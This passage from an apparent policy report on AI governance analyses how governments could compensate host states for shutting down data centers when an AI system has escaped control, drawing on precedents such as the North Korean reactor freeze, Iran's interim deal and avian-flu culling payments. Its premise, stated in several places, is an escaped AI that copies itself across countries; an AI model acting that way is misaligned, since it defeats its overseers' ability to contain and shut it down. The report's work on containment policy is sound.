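| $0.1 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.8 billion | Two-thirds |
| $0.4 billion | $0.6 billion | $1.1 billion | A third |
| $0.8 billion | $1.0 billion | $1.5 billion | A fifth |
| $1.6 billion | $1.8 billion | $2.3 billion | A ninth |

Even at a fixed rent of $3 an hour, the total varies sixfold. Two governments could agree on every meter reading and still disagree about the total by more than a billion dollars.

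A compensation plan would also have to account for who bears the losses. If an American cloud company owns the data centers, the lost rent falls mainly on its shareholders, while the host country loses wages, taxes and local services. Compensating the company for lost rent would do little to persuade the host government.

### Paying a state to stop and paying victims

Legal writing on AI compensation is mostly about people AI systems have already harmed. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, compares how existing regimes handle vaccine injuries, financial crises, nuclear accidents and environmental damage. She considers only third-party victims and excludes the losses of AI developers, owners and deployers, which are the main direct losses in a suspension.

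Compensation normally goes to victims after the harm, usually from whoever created the risk. In a suspension, a government that fears becoming a victim pays the state where the danger is located. The payment is meant to influence the host state's decision, so the host must trust, before anything has happened, that it will be paid. Causation is simpler than in most AI injury cases, because the operator lost its rental income when it cut the power. Agreeing on the sum is harder, because a victim can normally claim only the loss, whereas a host can ask for as much as the requesting state stands to lose.

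The two kinds of payment overlap when the escaped model came from the requesting state. The host is then more like an injured bystander, and its voters may see the money as damages. If one of the host's own companies let the system escape, taxpayers in the requesting state will object to rewarding the host. It may be unclear in the first week which of these happened.

No-fault schemes can pay compensation before anyone determines who is at fault. Tran explains that during the COVID-19 pandemic, international programs compensated people injured by vaccines without requiring proof of fault, including in conflict zones and countries with weak courts. A suspension agreement could similarly provide immediate payment and deduct it from any damages a court later awards.

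Tran finds wide scholarly support for no-fault compensation but much less for having governments fund all of it. AI companies work mainly for profit, and full public funding could let them keep the gains while taxpayers bear the losses. For nuclear accidents, the Paris Convention of 1960 and its supporting agreements divide the cost. Private insurance covers at least €700 million, the state where the plant is located at least another €500 million, and the member states jointly at least another €300 million.

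An agreement could divide the cost of a suspension by time. Operators might insure the first two days, the host government might cover the rest of the first week, and the requesting state might pay for everything after that. The requesting state would then have a financial reason to end the suspension promptly, which might reassure a host that fears a prolonged one.

### Four ways to pay

The nuclear and vaccine compensation schemes don't pay anyone to switch something off, so they apply to an AI suspension only by analogy. The main choice is whether to set the money aside before an emergency.

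A standing fund could compensate operators and host states for losses from a suspension. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, discusses a global fund financed by leading AI developers and the states that host them. That fund is meant for development grants, but similar contributors could finance suspensions. An annual levy of $30 on each of the world's roughly 20 million leading AI chips would raise about $3 billion in five years, enough to compensate five hosts with losses as large as the example's. The fund's managers would pay when inspectors certified that the machines were off. Operators could receive their rent within days, and the host government could receive a separate sum for public services.

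Contributors would quarrel over such a fund. Tran describes disputes in nuclear law over whether careful countries should pay for mismanagement elsewhere, and whether states with small nuclear sectors should share liability for larger, riskier ones. A levy per chip eases the second problem, because a country with few chips pays little, but careful countries would still be paying for others' mismanagement.

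During the crisis, the requesting state's leader can promise compensation without preparation, offering a sum within hours, usually to the host government. Payment may take months, because in many countries the legislature must approve the spending. Existing programs are too small to draw on. According to Dennis and colleagues, the US export credit bank authorized nearly $8 million to help countries buy American AI technology between January 2020 and September 2023, and a US partnership on inclusive AI pledged $100 million. Even the low estimate of the host's rent is twice that pledge.

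Delays in compensation would hurt some operators more than others. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports investors' worries about specialist cloud companies that borrowed heavily to buy chips. Such a company would still owe interest while its machines were off, and could default while two governments discussed its claim. If the host government trusted the promise of compensation, it could lend the company the money in the meantime.

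Insurance can pay faster if an agreed trigger releases a set sum without a damage assessment. A Caribbean insurance pool founded in 2007 covers hurricanes and earthquakes this way and aims to pay member governments within 14 days. For a suspension, the trigger could be a formal request from an authorized government, together with a certified fall in power use to below 5 percent of the usual load. Requiring the request would stop an operator from collecting by switching off in a slow week. Operators would insure their rent, the government would insure its services, and each would receive its own payout.

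The trigger for compensation has to suit the speed of the emergency. The World Bank's pandemic insurance paid out only after an outbreak had lasted 12 weeks and met other conditions. COVID-19 met them on March 31, 2020, two months after the World Health Organization had declared an emergency. A trigger that required proof of a loss of control would also pay too late, because the host needs the money to agree to the halt.

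If the chance of a suspension is assumed to be 2 percent a year, covering the host's $0.6 billion would cost an average of $12 million a year. Insurers would charge more, because one escaped system could lead to claims from every host at once. Tran notes that Lloyd's insurers have begun covering some AI losses, but private insurers do best with risks that are foreseeable and bounded. The United States had a similar problem with nuclear power. Companies hesitated to invest until the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined $50 million to $65 million of private cover per operator with a federal guarantee. Governments that expect to request suspensions could guarantee the insurers in the same way.

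The last option is payment in kind, with replacement computing going straight to the customers who have lost service. There may be little to spare, however. SemiAnalysis' price table lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February through April 2026. The 50,000-chip cluster that Anthropic gave up is one of the larger blocks on offer, but it has only a quarter as many chips as the host would switch off. Covering only essential services is more realistic. If these need 2 percent of the host's chips, renting 4,000 Blackwell chips for 14 days at $11 per chip per hour would cost about $15 million and would prevent some of the worst knock-on losses.

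A requesting state that suspends its own training could lend the host some of the chips this frees up. The host would have to check every program it moved to avoid carrying the escaped system abroad, and its privacy laws might forbid sending patient records.

### AI benefits as an inducement

Compensation in kind can also begin years before an emergency. Dennis and colleagues suggest making access to AI benefits conditional on taking part in international safety efforts. Their model is Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American program that promoted civilian nuclear technology. The benefits could be computing or other resources, access to finished AI systems, or a share of the profits. Dennis and colleagues don't discuss suspensions, but the conditions could include a duty to suspend on request.

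The host would then lose a continuing benefit by refusing. If membership brings it computing worth $0.2 billion a year for ten years, the present value at a 10 percent discount rate is about $1.2 billion, twice the example's direct cost of halting. The threat of withdrawal works only if the host still values the benefit when the request comes and believes that refusing would end it.

Dennis and colleagues point out that cash is the most flexible benefit for the recipient, because it can buy computing or anything else. Cloud computing gives the provider more flexibility, since the provider can reduce or withdraw it at any time, so a government that has built its public services on borrowed computing may feel less secure than one that received nothing. Shared resources also depend on one another, so chips are of limited use to a country without trained staff or reliable electricity.

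Scher and colleagues would offer treaty members a similar inducement, access to AI infrastructure, though they consider economic sanctions and visa bans stronger. Access may attract a country with little computing power of its own, but a country with 400 megawatts of data centers already has much of what the coalition is offering. The offer may appeal less to that country unless the coalition can cut off its supply of new chips.

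Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading AI state could restrict trade in a technology and then offer to ease the restrictions in return for concessions. This would turn an inducement into pressure. Washington's new chip licenses put five possible host countries in roughly this position. An offer to waive the licenses might cost the US Treasury nothing and be worth more to Malaysia than cash, but Malaysians could reasonably object to making concessions for chips that companies used to sell them without restriction.

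Access to models also raises a safety problem. Dennis and colleagues note that wider access to powerful systems helps people who would misuse them, and that nobody can practically recall capabilities once they have spread widely. A requesting state should therefore not compensate a host for containing one model by giving it the weights of another. It could instead offer access through the developer's interface, which lets the developer limit what users do, but the host would again depend on the provider.

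### Hazards and their remedies

Full compensation may make operators careless. Suppose $5 million a year of extra security would cut the annual chance of an escape that forces a suspension from 3 percent to 1 percent. An uninsured host facing a $0.6 billion loss would save an expected $12 million a year, more than the security costs, but a fully insured host would save nothing. If the host instead bears a fixed share of each loss, that share must exceed 5/12, or about 42 percent, before the security pays for itself. The host would then lose more than $250 million in every suspension, which would make it less willing to consent.

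Deductibles are therefore only a partial remedy. A better one is to make cover conditional on security practices that an auditor has checked before any emergency, such as monitoring of outgoing traffic and a tested shutdown procedure. But the requesting state will want even a negligent host to stop, and it can't easily refuse to pay in the middle of a crisis. It could pay every host immediately, then treat the payment as a loan if a later audit finds that the host had neglected its duties.

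A host may also refuse in order to get more compensation. It might be willing to accept $1.7 billion but demand $10 billion because it knows that the requesting state fears a much larger loss. If several countries hold copies, each can also hold out to be the last to agree, and the requesting state may end up paying each host as much as it would pay a sole host.

Agreeing on a payment rate in advance makes haggling harder. In the example, $36,000 per megawatt-day would cover the rent at $3 an hour, and about $107,000 would cover the whole $0.6 billion. The payment could fall by a tenth for each day a host delays disconnecting its sites. A requesting state would still be tempted to offer a stubborn host more, so the agreement should entitle every host to the best terms any of them receives. With five hosts of equal size, giving one an extra $0.5 billion would then cost the requesting state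 $2.5 billion in total, and each host would know that the state had good reason to refuse.

These measures do not stop a government determined to extort others. A government that wants to keep the system, or that knows how badly others need its consent, can refuse the tariff and wait. It could also collect the money by falsely claiming that a system had escaped. A finding by a joint technical team protects against false claims, but if a government refuses fair compensation when the danger is real, the requesting state must choose between paying more and applying pressure.

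A tariff also limits inflated claims, because a meter reading settles most of what the parties would otherwise dispute. Its weakness is that prices change. Asianet Newsable cites figures from the venture capital firm a16z showing that the rental price of Nvidia's B200 rose 120 percent between January and late October 2026. A tariff set at the January price would have covered less than half of the rent by late October.

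Governments could tie the tariff to a published index, but they would have to agree on which one. The gap between October's completed and advertised H100 prices comes to $53 million over 67.2 million chip-hours. They should also use an average from before the request, since switching off 200,000 chips could itself push prices up. Exchanges plan to list futures based on such indexes, which would let a fund protect itself against rising prices, but the futures still lacked regulators' approval this autumn, according to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?*. The US regulator's request for comments on these futures could test whether computing is standardized enough to trade as a commodity.

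Knock-on losses need a slower procedure. The fund could pay the tariff at once and let a claims panel consider other losses over the following year, with a deductible to exclude small claims and a ceiling of perhaps twice the rent. Some hosts with heavy losses would not recover the full amount, and they would know this before agreeing. The host government could add its own money for services it considers essential.

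The opposite danger is that the promised money never arrives. Once the system is contained, the requesting state has what it wanted, and its legislature may prefer to spend the money at home. Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target of 0.7 percent of national income in 2023. They expect this record to make potential recipients skeptical of promises about AI benefits. Some countries that stopped dangerous activities in return for money have waited years for it.

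With escrow, the requesting state deposits the money with a third party before the halt, and the third party releases it as the host meets agreed conditions. The host might receive 20 percent when inspectors confirm that the sites are offline, 5 percent for each day of a 14-day halt, and the last 10 percent after a final inspection. The final payment would discourage the host from secretly restarting in the last days. Unless the two states have agreed otherwise, the host could restart after day 14 if the requesting state did not deposit more money.

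Both sides have to trust whoever holds the deposit. The requesting state will want the bank to stop paying if inspectors find the machines running, and the host will want to be sure that nothing else can stop the payments. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's foreign reserves, so a Chinese host would probably want a bank beyond their reach.

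## What earlier payments for stopping a dangerous activity achieved

Governments have previously paid to freeze reactors in North Korea, limit uranium enrichment in Iran, close Soviet-designed power plants and cull infected poultry. Ecuador offered to leave oil in the ground for a price, but hardly anyone paid. None of these cases involved computers, and most took months or years to negotiate, but they still provide evidence of how recipients behaved when money came late and what they wanted besides money.

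### Fuel oil for a reactor freeze in North Korea

In the Agreed Framework of October 21, 1994, North Korea promised to freeze five nuclear facilities: a small working reactor, two larger unfinished ones, a fuel factory and a plant that extracted plutonium from used fuel. The United States promised to arrange two modern reactors, less suited to making bomb material, by a target date of 2003. According to the Congressional Research Service (2002), the United States would also supply 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year from 1996 until the first reactor was ready. It also gave North Korea formal assurances against the threat or use of American nuclear weapons, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

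North Korea froze its nuclear program before anyone had promised it oil. In June 1994, during a visit by former president Jimmy Carter, it agreed to the freeze while it held talks with the United States. IAEA inspectors visited in late November and confirmed that the three working facilities had shut down and that construction of the other two reactors had stopped. They then kept a continuous presence in the country. According to *Difficulties in Accomplishing IAEA's Activities in North Korea* (1998), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, the inspectors relied mainly on seals, backed by video cameras. Where North Korea refused seals, they carried out inspections with 20 minutes to an hour of notice.

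The IAEA was confident that the five facilities had stopped, but it could not rule out hidden parts for the two unfinished reactors. North Korea claimed to have made only half of the graphite blocks for one and none for the other. It also refused to let inspectors put instruments on its tanks of liquid nuclear waste, which held evidence of how much plutonium it had made earlier. The agreement tied inspections of past activity to progress on the new reactors, so any delay in building them also postponed the inspections. An AI host could use a similar clause to withhold its pre-halt logs, which may be the only record of where copies of the system went.

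North Korea also insisted on running some equipment in the plutonium plant briefly each month, so that it would still work if the agreement collapsed. States that suspend AI work will probably want to keep their machines ready to restart too, and inspectors will have to watch the maintenance.

Under the Agreed Framework, paying North Korea in heavy fuel oil proved harder than freezing its reactors. *Heavy Fuel Oil Delivered to North Korea Under the Agreed Framework* (Jones 1999), testimony to Congress, reports that 1.9 million metric tons had been delivered by July 1999, at a cost of $222 million. Shipments were irregular for the first three years because the international consortium that bought most of the oil often lacked the money. North Korea responded by stockpiling, and by June 1999 it had about 110,000 tons in storage, some of it in open pits. The consortium's meters measured only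 the oil that power plants burned, and they broke down repeatedly. State Department officials thought perhaps 5 percent of the oil had gone to unauthorized uses. A state that requests a suspension and lends the host replacement chips would have similar difficulty tracking their use.

The new reactors fell much further behind. Builders broke ground in August 1997, and a year later there was still no delivery schedule. Washington halted the oil in the fall of 2002, after North Korea reportedly admitted to a secret uranium program (Manyin and Nikitin 2012, *Foreign Assistance to North Korea*). By then the United States had spent about $400 million, and North Korea was complaining about the slow work on the reactors. In December North Korea removed the seals and expelled the inspectors. It restarted its reactor early in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The consortium never finished either of the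 new reactors.

The freeze kept North Korea from making plutonium at the named sites for eight years, a considerable result for about $50 million of oil a year. It did not stop the uranium program, which was at other sites. A host could likewise keep its named data centers shut down while a copy of the AI system ran on chips it had never declared.

Two later deals with North Korea were smaller. From 2007 the United States and other countries again supplied oil, in return for disabling the plutonium facilities as well as freezing them. Manyin and Nikitin report that the talks broke down in 2008 largely over whether inspectors could check suspected sites elsewhere. On February 29, 2012, North Korea announced a moratorium on nuclear tests, long-range missile launches and enrichment at its main site, and the United States announced 240,000 tons of food aid in lots of 20,000. The two governments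 issued separate statements that differed in several respects. Less than three weeks later North Korea announced a satellite launch, which American negotiators had reportedly warned would violate the deal. The United States suspended the aid before shipping any food. Planning to deliver the food in small lots limited what the United States could lose, but it did not prevent the two sides from interpreting their agreement differently.

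### Iran's own money, in eight instalments

The *Joint Plan of Action*, signed in Geneva on November 24, 2013, was meant to hold Iran's nuclear program in place while Iran negotiated a lasting agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran had suspended enrichment once before, in 2003–05. This time it could continue enriching uranium, but for six months from January 20, 2014, it would stay at or below 5 percent, far below weapons grade. It also agreed to dilute or convert its stock of near-20-percent material, which is much closer to weapons grade, to add no centrifuges, and to let IAEA inspectors enter its two enrichment plants every day.

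In return, Iran received $4.2 billion of its own oil revenue, which sanctions had locked up in foreign banks. Six payments of $550 million were scheduled for fixed dates between February 1 and July 20. Two more, of $450 million each, depended on the IAEA confirming that Iran had diluted half, and later all, of the material it had promised to dilute. If either side had walked away after a payment, the other would have lost roughly one instalment, or 13 percent of the total. The escrow schedule suggested earlier for an AI suspension works the same way, except that it uses days instead of months.

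Iran was also paid quickly. Its first instalment arrived 12 days after the halt began, whereas the oil consortium for North Korea had to raise funds year after year. The US administration could release Iran's revenue by waiving sanctions, without asking Congress for money. A state requesting an emergency AI suspension could save time by offering something its executive already controls, such as export licenses for chips.

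The Arms Control Association notes that inspectors confirmed on the first day that Iran had stopped enriching to 20 percent. When the parties extended the deal for a second time in November 2014, the US secretary of state said both sides had kept their commitments. The long-term agreement came in July 2015, by which time the six-month halt had lasted eighteen months. The United States left that agreement in 2018. A host asked to suspend for 14 days would notice that Iran's halt was prolonged, though Iran received further instalments of its frozen revenue with the extensions.

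The $4.2 billion was small compared with what the sanctions cost Iran. By mid-2013 they had cut its oil exports to about a million barrels a day, roughly a third of the level two years earlier by the Arms Control Association's account. Buyers had to hold the proceeds in accounts that Iran could use only for trade with the buying country. The Obama administration estimated that the remaining oil sanctions would still cost Iran about $30 billion over the six months, seven times the amount returned in instalments. Iran gained partial relief from a harm that the other parties had inflicted. It also wanted recognition of its right to enrich, and under the preamble the final settlement would include a "mutually defined enrichment programme".

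### Closing Chernobyl, and closing reactors to join the EU

After the 1986 accident, Ukraine kept running Chernobyl's other three reactors, one of which closed after a fire in 1991. The plant lacked a containment structure and other safety features that Western governments considered critical, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet on Chornobyl/G-7 Action Plan* (1995). The remaining two reactors supplied 5 percent of the country's electricity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Is Due to Be Closed by the Year 2000*, and European credits for Ukraine's oil and gas imports had depended on closing them.

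Ukraine first asked for $4 billion to close Chernobyl, but relaxed that demand in October 1995, according to *Ukraine drops its price to shut Chernobyl* (Reeves, 1995). The *Memorandum of Understanding between The Governments of The G-7 Countries*, signed in Ottawa on December 20, 1995, after four years of talks, listed $498 million in committed grants and $1,809 million in loans, some of which still depended on feasibility studies. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chernobyl* had described the text as not legally binding when negotiators finished it in November. In Down To Earth's *Chernobyl impasse solved*, a source close to the talks said the wording was deliberately ambiguous so that both sides could claim victory. The same article noted that the G7 was offering no more money than it had already agreed to give.

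President Kuchma wanted replacement electricity and jobs for the plant's workers, and proposed a gas-fired power station nearby. The memorandum instead supported loans to finish two nuclear reactors elsewhere in Ukraine. It set aside $4 million, less than 1 percent of the grants, for planning how to help the workers. Officials were to meet at least once a year to review progress, and they needed no special inspectors to check whether the plant was generating electricity.

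Ukraine closed one Chernobyl reactor in November 1996, as promised, but made closing the last one conditional on loans for two replacement reactors. The head of its nuclear power company, quoted by Nuclear Engineering International, said that if the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development did not meet its obligations, "we shall continue working". On December 7, 2000, the bank approved $215 million for the replacements, and eight days later Ukraine shut down Chernobyl for good. Within a year, Ukraine and the bank had failed to agree on the loan's conditions. Ukraine finished the replacement reactors in 2004, largely with its own money and Russian help.

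Ukraine closed the plant before receiving the largest inducement, which then did not come in the form it expected. By then it had little left to bargain with. A state hosting AI data centers would keep more leverage because it could switch them back on in hours, but being able to restart so quickly would also make its halt less valuable to the requesting state.

Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria closed eight Soviet-designed reactors between 2002 and 2009, on dates set in the terms of their accession to the European Union. Bulgaria shut the last two it had agreed to close just before it joined. The EU committed about €3.8 billion to the three countries up to 2020, mostly for dismantling the plants and dealing with the effects on their energy supply. The money covered some of their losses, but EU membership was the larger incentive.

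The clearest case is Lithuania, whose Ignalina plant had reactors of the same basic design as Chernobyl's and produced about 70 percent of the country's electricity. In an October 2008 referendum, nearly nine in ten voters wanted to keep the plant running, though turnout was too low for the result to count. The government closed it on December 31, 2009, as the EU accession treaty required. Slovakia came closer to breaking its promise. When Russia cut off gas supplies in January 2009, the government announced that it would restart a reactor it had shut down days earlier. The European Commission objected that this would violate the treaty, and Slovakia dropped the plan once the gas returned. In Ukraine, which was not offered EU membership, the closing date remained negotiable until the final weeks.

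### Paying farmers to report sick birds

Payments for culled poultry are the only precedent here that operates as fast as an AI emergency. Birds die within about 72 hours of showing symptoms of highly pathogenic avian influenza. The farmer usually knows first, and can either report the disease and lose the flock or sell the birds before anyone notices. Data center operators may have a similar choice when they find signs of an escaped AI system.

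Low compensation rates seem to push farmers to sell their birds instead of handing them over. The World Bank's *Enhancing Control of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza in Developing Countries through Compensation* (2006) describes a Southeast Asian country that paid 15 percent of market value. Farmers there brought in their young and weak birds and sold the best ones, even when they were diseased. Paying more than the market price is also dangerous, because people will bring healthy birds into an infected area to collect the money. The World Bank recommends paying 75 to 90 percent of the pre-outbreak price, and never less than half.

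Delay appears to matter even more. In one Southeast Asian country, farmers presented significantly more birds for culling when paid within 24 hours than when they waited the usual six weeks or longer. In interviews for *The Perceived Value of Passive Animal Health Surveillance*, Vietnamese poultry farmers described waits of several months to more than a year. Many had bought feed on credit that they had to repay within two to four months, so they preferred to sell their birds. Kanamori and Jimba (2007) reported in *Compensation for Avian Influenza Cleanup* that Nigeria owed farmers more than $400,000 because the ministry had run short of cash.

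A six-week wait probably matters because farmers who don't see their neighbors getting paid doubt that they will be paid themselves. Interest alone can't explain the effect. For a farmer who pays 5 percent a month on debts (an invented rate), compensation of 75 percent after six weeks is worth about 70 percent today, which is still a decent offer. If the farmer also sees a 40 percent chance that the money never comes, the offer is worth only about 42 percent, the same as if payment were certain but took a year. Similarly, for the host in the earlier example, a year's delay in repaying its $0.6 billion would cost about $60 million in interest at 10 percent, but a 40 percent chance of never being paid would take $240 million off the value of the promise.

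Some compensation rules also gave farmers bad incentives. One North African country paid 60 percent more for birds that had died than for suspect birds culled nearby, which rewarded farmers for waiting. In an AI emergency, a payment that grew with the damage would also reward delay. After a North African government that had compensated all farms decided to pay only large ones, small farms stopped reporting completely, though the virus kept spreading among them. If governments compensated only the largest cloud companies, smaller operators would have little reason to report an infection.

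This evidence is weaker than it looks. The World Bank concedes there is little evidence that higher compensation rates lead to more reporting, and even less that they help control the disease. Its most striking examples come from unnamed countries and lack comparison groups. Culling was also compulsory, so payment was never the only reason to comply. In Indonesia, farmers received well under the market price, yet culling reportedly reached a reasonable level, especially where authorities strictly enforced limits on moving birds. No one could enforce an AI suspension on a sovereign host in that way, though a host government could enforce one on its own companies.

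### The price nobody paid in Ecuador

In 2007 Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, offered to leave about 850 million barrels of oil in the ground under Yasuní National Park, in the Amazon, if other countries and donors paid $3.6 billion over 13 years. The sum was about half of what Ecuador expected to earn from the oil. Drilling would endanger the forest and its people, and burning the oil would harm the climate by releasing some 400 million tons of carbon dioxide.

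To protect contributors, Ecuador promised refunds if it ever drilled, and the United Nations Development Programme held the money in a trust fund set up in August 2010. President Correa had rejected an early version of the fund's terms that January as an affront to sovereignty, and his foreign minister resigned. Germany, an early supporter, later declined to pay into the fund, partly because its development minister feared setting a precedent for other countries with oil under their forests.

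By August 2013 the fund had received about $13 million, less than 0.4 percent of the target, and Correa abandoned the plan. Pledges of all kinds came to about $116 million. Drilling began in 2016. In 2023 about 59 percent of Ecuador's voters chose to stop it without any foreign payment. The government has been slow to carry out the decision.

Yasuní's potential donors each had reason to wait for others to pay, because a cooler climate would benefit them whether they contributed or not. Several governments threatened by the same AI system might also haggle over who should pay the host. They would be much more frightened than Yasuní's donors, but they would have only days to settle their shares. A standing fund like the one discussed earlier would spare them that negotiation.

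### How much the payments did by themselves

| Case | Time to reach agreement | From agreement to halt | Paid or promised | Who checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1994 | 19 months from the start of the crisis | About a month; a provisional freeze was already in place | About $400 million from the US by 2003, mostly oil; two reactors promised | IAEA | Held for eight years at the named sites |
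| Iran, 2013 | About eight months of direct US-Iranian talks | Eight weeks | $4.2 billion in the first six months | IAEA | Extended until a fuller deal in 2015 |
| Chernobyl, 1995 | Four years | Five years | $2.3 billion, mostly loans | Yearly meetings | Closed in 2000 |
| EU entrants | Several years | Up to several years | About €3.8 billion | European Commission | Closed on treaty dates |
| Avian influenza | Rates set in advance or during the outbreak | Days | 15 to 100 percent of market value | Veterinary services | Varied with rate, delay and enforcement |
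| Yasuní | Six years of fundraising | Never secured | $13 million of $3.6 billion | UN trust fund | Drilling from 2016 |

In every case where the activity stopped, payment was combined with some other pressure or reward. In June 1994, North Korea agreed to a provisional freeze while the United States was seeking UN sanctions and considering an attack on its reactor site. The threat, or the prospect of talks, therefore probably explains the quick start better than oil does. Oil may have mattered more later, since the deliveries met a large part of the country's need for that fuel (45 percent in 1996, by one consultant's estimate) and North Korea ended the freeze within weeks of losing them. But the United States had just accused it of cheating, and the freeze had earlier survived three years of irregular deliveries.

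Sanctions mattered even more in Iran. The host's inequality would count the $4.2 billion as T, the compensation, but would omit the $30 billion that Iran was still losing, because it leaves out threats. The interim deal therefore doesn't show that a few billion dollars alone can buy a halt. Sanctions also take time to hurt, and the strictest measures against Iran's oil had been in force for well over a year when Iran signed.

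Ecuador's Yasuní initiative is the closest case to a test of payment alone, since no one was threatening Ecuador. It is weak evidence on whether host states will accept money, because the buyers never paid the price Ecuador had set. Ecuador might well have kept the bargain if they had. The case does show that payers may fail to provide the money.

The reactor closures suggest that payment works better when the host wants something lasting that only the payer can give. EU membership met both conditions, and the entrants closed their reactors on the agreed dates even when voters or an energy crisis gave them reason to keep running them. A requesting state can't offer anything comparable in a week.

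### How far the cases carry over to AI

The stopped activities were easy to find and hard to move. Everyone knew where Chernobyl was, and its reactors could not be moved during the loan talks. Inspectors could photograph North Korea's unfinished reactors a few times a year to check whether anyone had added to them. Negotiators therefore lost little by spending years on the details, except with avian influenza, which spread while farmers waited. An escaped AI system could copy itself to other countries and would spread faster than avian influenza, and there may be no full list of the places where it is running.

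The payers also knew roughly what they would get for their money. A month without 20-percent enrichment slows the growth of Iran's uranium stock, which is useful even if Iran resumes the next month. But an AI suspension that misses even one copy of a system may achieve almost nothing. Paying for each machine switched off, as governments pay for culled birds, is practical, but a state would receive money for its effort even if the system was not contained.

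The sample is also biased, because it consists mostly of agreed payments. Offers that a government refused in private leave few records, so the cases can't show how often money fails. These recipients also gave up less, and less suddenly, than a country that had to shut down all its AI computing would. Iran kept its centrifuges running at a lower level, and Ukraine had five years to prepare for losing Chernobyl's electricity.

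The precedents are least encouraging on speed, and the two fastest halts happened for different reasons. North Korea froze its nuclear program within days in June 1994, under threat and in exchange for talks rather than money. Farmers give up their birds within days when the law requires it and they know what they will be paid. None of these precedents shows a host government stopping a dangerous activity within two weeks because another government offered to pay, when it was neither under threat nor bound by such a law.

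## Guarantees against exploiting the pause

A host government may accept the evidence of danger and the offer of money and still refuse to suspend, because it fears what others will do while its machines are off. In the earlier example, this fear costs $1 billion, more than the $0.6 billion of lost computing. It has four parts: a rival may train better models in the meantime, inspectors may spy, an enemy may attack while the host is weak, and the suspension may never end.

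### Why a sincere promise may not be enough

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when a settlement would leave both sides better off. One of his answers was the commitment problem. If a settlement will make one side stronger over time, both sides know that the stronger side will then want more and that no court can hold it to the original terms. The other side may therefore prefer to fight now. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), treat this as an extreme case of a wider problem. A state that is already much stronger can make another demand even if the first concession leaves the balance of power unchanged.

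A suspension weakens the host in the way Fearon describes, but usually not for long. Unlike ceded territory, which tends to stay lost, a data center can run again within hours. The host's weakness ends with the halt unless someone uses the time to do permanent damage.

A promise is self-enforcing if the state that made it would lose more by breaking it than it would gain. Suppose, using invented figures, that the requesting state would gain $50 million from exploiting the pause for each day the host is off. It has deposited $1 billion, which it forfeits if caught, and the chance of getting caught is 80 percent, so its expected loss from cheating is $800 million. Cheating on a 14-day suspension would bring in $700 million, less than the expected loss. Cheating on a 30-day suspension would bring in $1.5 billion, and the deposit would have to be almost $1.9 billion to prevent it. A shorter suspension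 therefore needs a smaller deposit.

The deposit also has to be out of the requesting state's reach. In August 2023 the United States agreed to unfreeze $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue in South Korean banks in return for five American detainees (Pauly 2025, *The Art of Coercion*). The money went to Qatar, which was to oversee its release, and Iran freed the detainees in September. Before Iran had drawn any of the money, Hamas, a Palestinian group that Iran supports, attacked Israel. Washington then pressed Qatar to freeze the funds again, although the deal had covered only the detainees.

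A requesting state could avoid this by placing the deposit in the host's territory, for example by delivering chips before the halt begins. If the requesting state then broke the agreement, the host could keep the chips without anyone's approval. But the host could also keep them after breaking the agreement itself, so the risk would shift to the requesting state.

### When the request comes with a threat

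A requesting state may threaten sanctions or even a strike on the data centers if the other state refuses. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a threat to shoot anyone who takes another step works only if people believe they will be safe standing still. Actions that make a state's threat more believable also make it harder to believe that the state will hold back if the other side complies, a problem Pauly calls the assurance dilemma.

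In the host's inequality, a threat adds (a − b) × P to the reasons for complying, where P is the harm threatened, a is the chance that the host suffers it after refusing, and b is the chance that it suffers it after complying. The host in the example is $1.7 billion short of consenting, and the threatened sanctions would cost it $5 billion. If a is 80 percent and b is zero, the threat is worth $4 billion and the host consents. If a stays at 80 percent but the host sees a 50 percent chance of sanctions even after it complies, the threat is worth only $1.5 billion and the host refuses. If the requesting state then prepares the sanctions so visibly that a rises to 95 percent and b to 70 percent, the threat's value falls to $1.25 billion.

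Pauly gives three reasons why a state might punish another that has complied, and each could arise in a suspension:

- It may have several demands and only one punishment. A host that suspends might still face chip restrictions because of a quarrel over smuggling. The requesting state can reduce this worry by tying a separate penalty to the suspension and dropping that penalty once the machines stop.
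- Other governments may be able to punish the host on their own. If five states make the request and one of them wants the host out of AI for good, the host needs to know that the other four can restrain it.
- Compliance may reveal something new. Inspectors who come to check a halt could find an undeclared military project, and the requesting state might then make further demands. It can ease this fear by showing the host beforehand what it already knows.

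Pauly collects scholars' estimates of how often American threats have succeeded, which range from 18 to 31 percent. These rates may understate how well threats work, because governments that give in before anyone threatens them publicly may not be counted.

Cebul and colleagues tested the role of assurances on 1,028 Americans in March 2018. Participants read about an imaginary 2025 crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognize its claim to islands that Japan administers. Some read that China had kept an earlier territorial bargain with Vietnam, and others that it had pressed Vietnam for more. Those who read that China had kept the bargain were about 13 percent less willing to resist. Describing China as the stronger military power in the region made its threats more believable and its assurances less so, and the effect on threats was roughly twice as large. The public's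 response to a fictional dispute is weak evidence of how a cabinet would treat a request to shut down data centers. Still, if past restraint matters to cabinets too, a state can't build a reputation for it in the week it requests a suspension.

Assurances may not always be worth the effort. In *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, Andrew Kydd and Roseanne McManus conclude from a formal model that threats are widely useful in negotiations but assurances are necessary only when war would follow without them. However, their model concerns war, and a host's refusal to suspend need not lead to war. Pauly's theory covers only demands backed by threats, so a host that receives a plain request faces the commitment problem but not the assurance dilemma. This is a reason for the requesting state to ask before making threats.

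### Protection against rivals, spies and attackers

The requesting state can ease the host's fear of being overtaken by freezing its own training under monitoring. However much of its computing the requesting state freezes, the host needs a remedy if training resumes. Scher and colleagues propose initially giving inspectors continuous physical access to AI chips so they can tell whether the chips are training new models or running existing ones. They concede that such checks could leak sensitive information, so the requesting state would have its own reason to fear spying.

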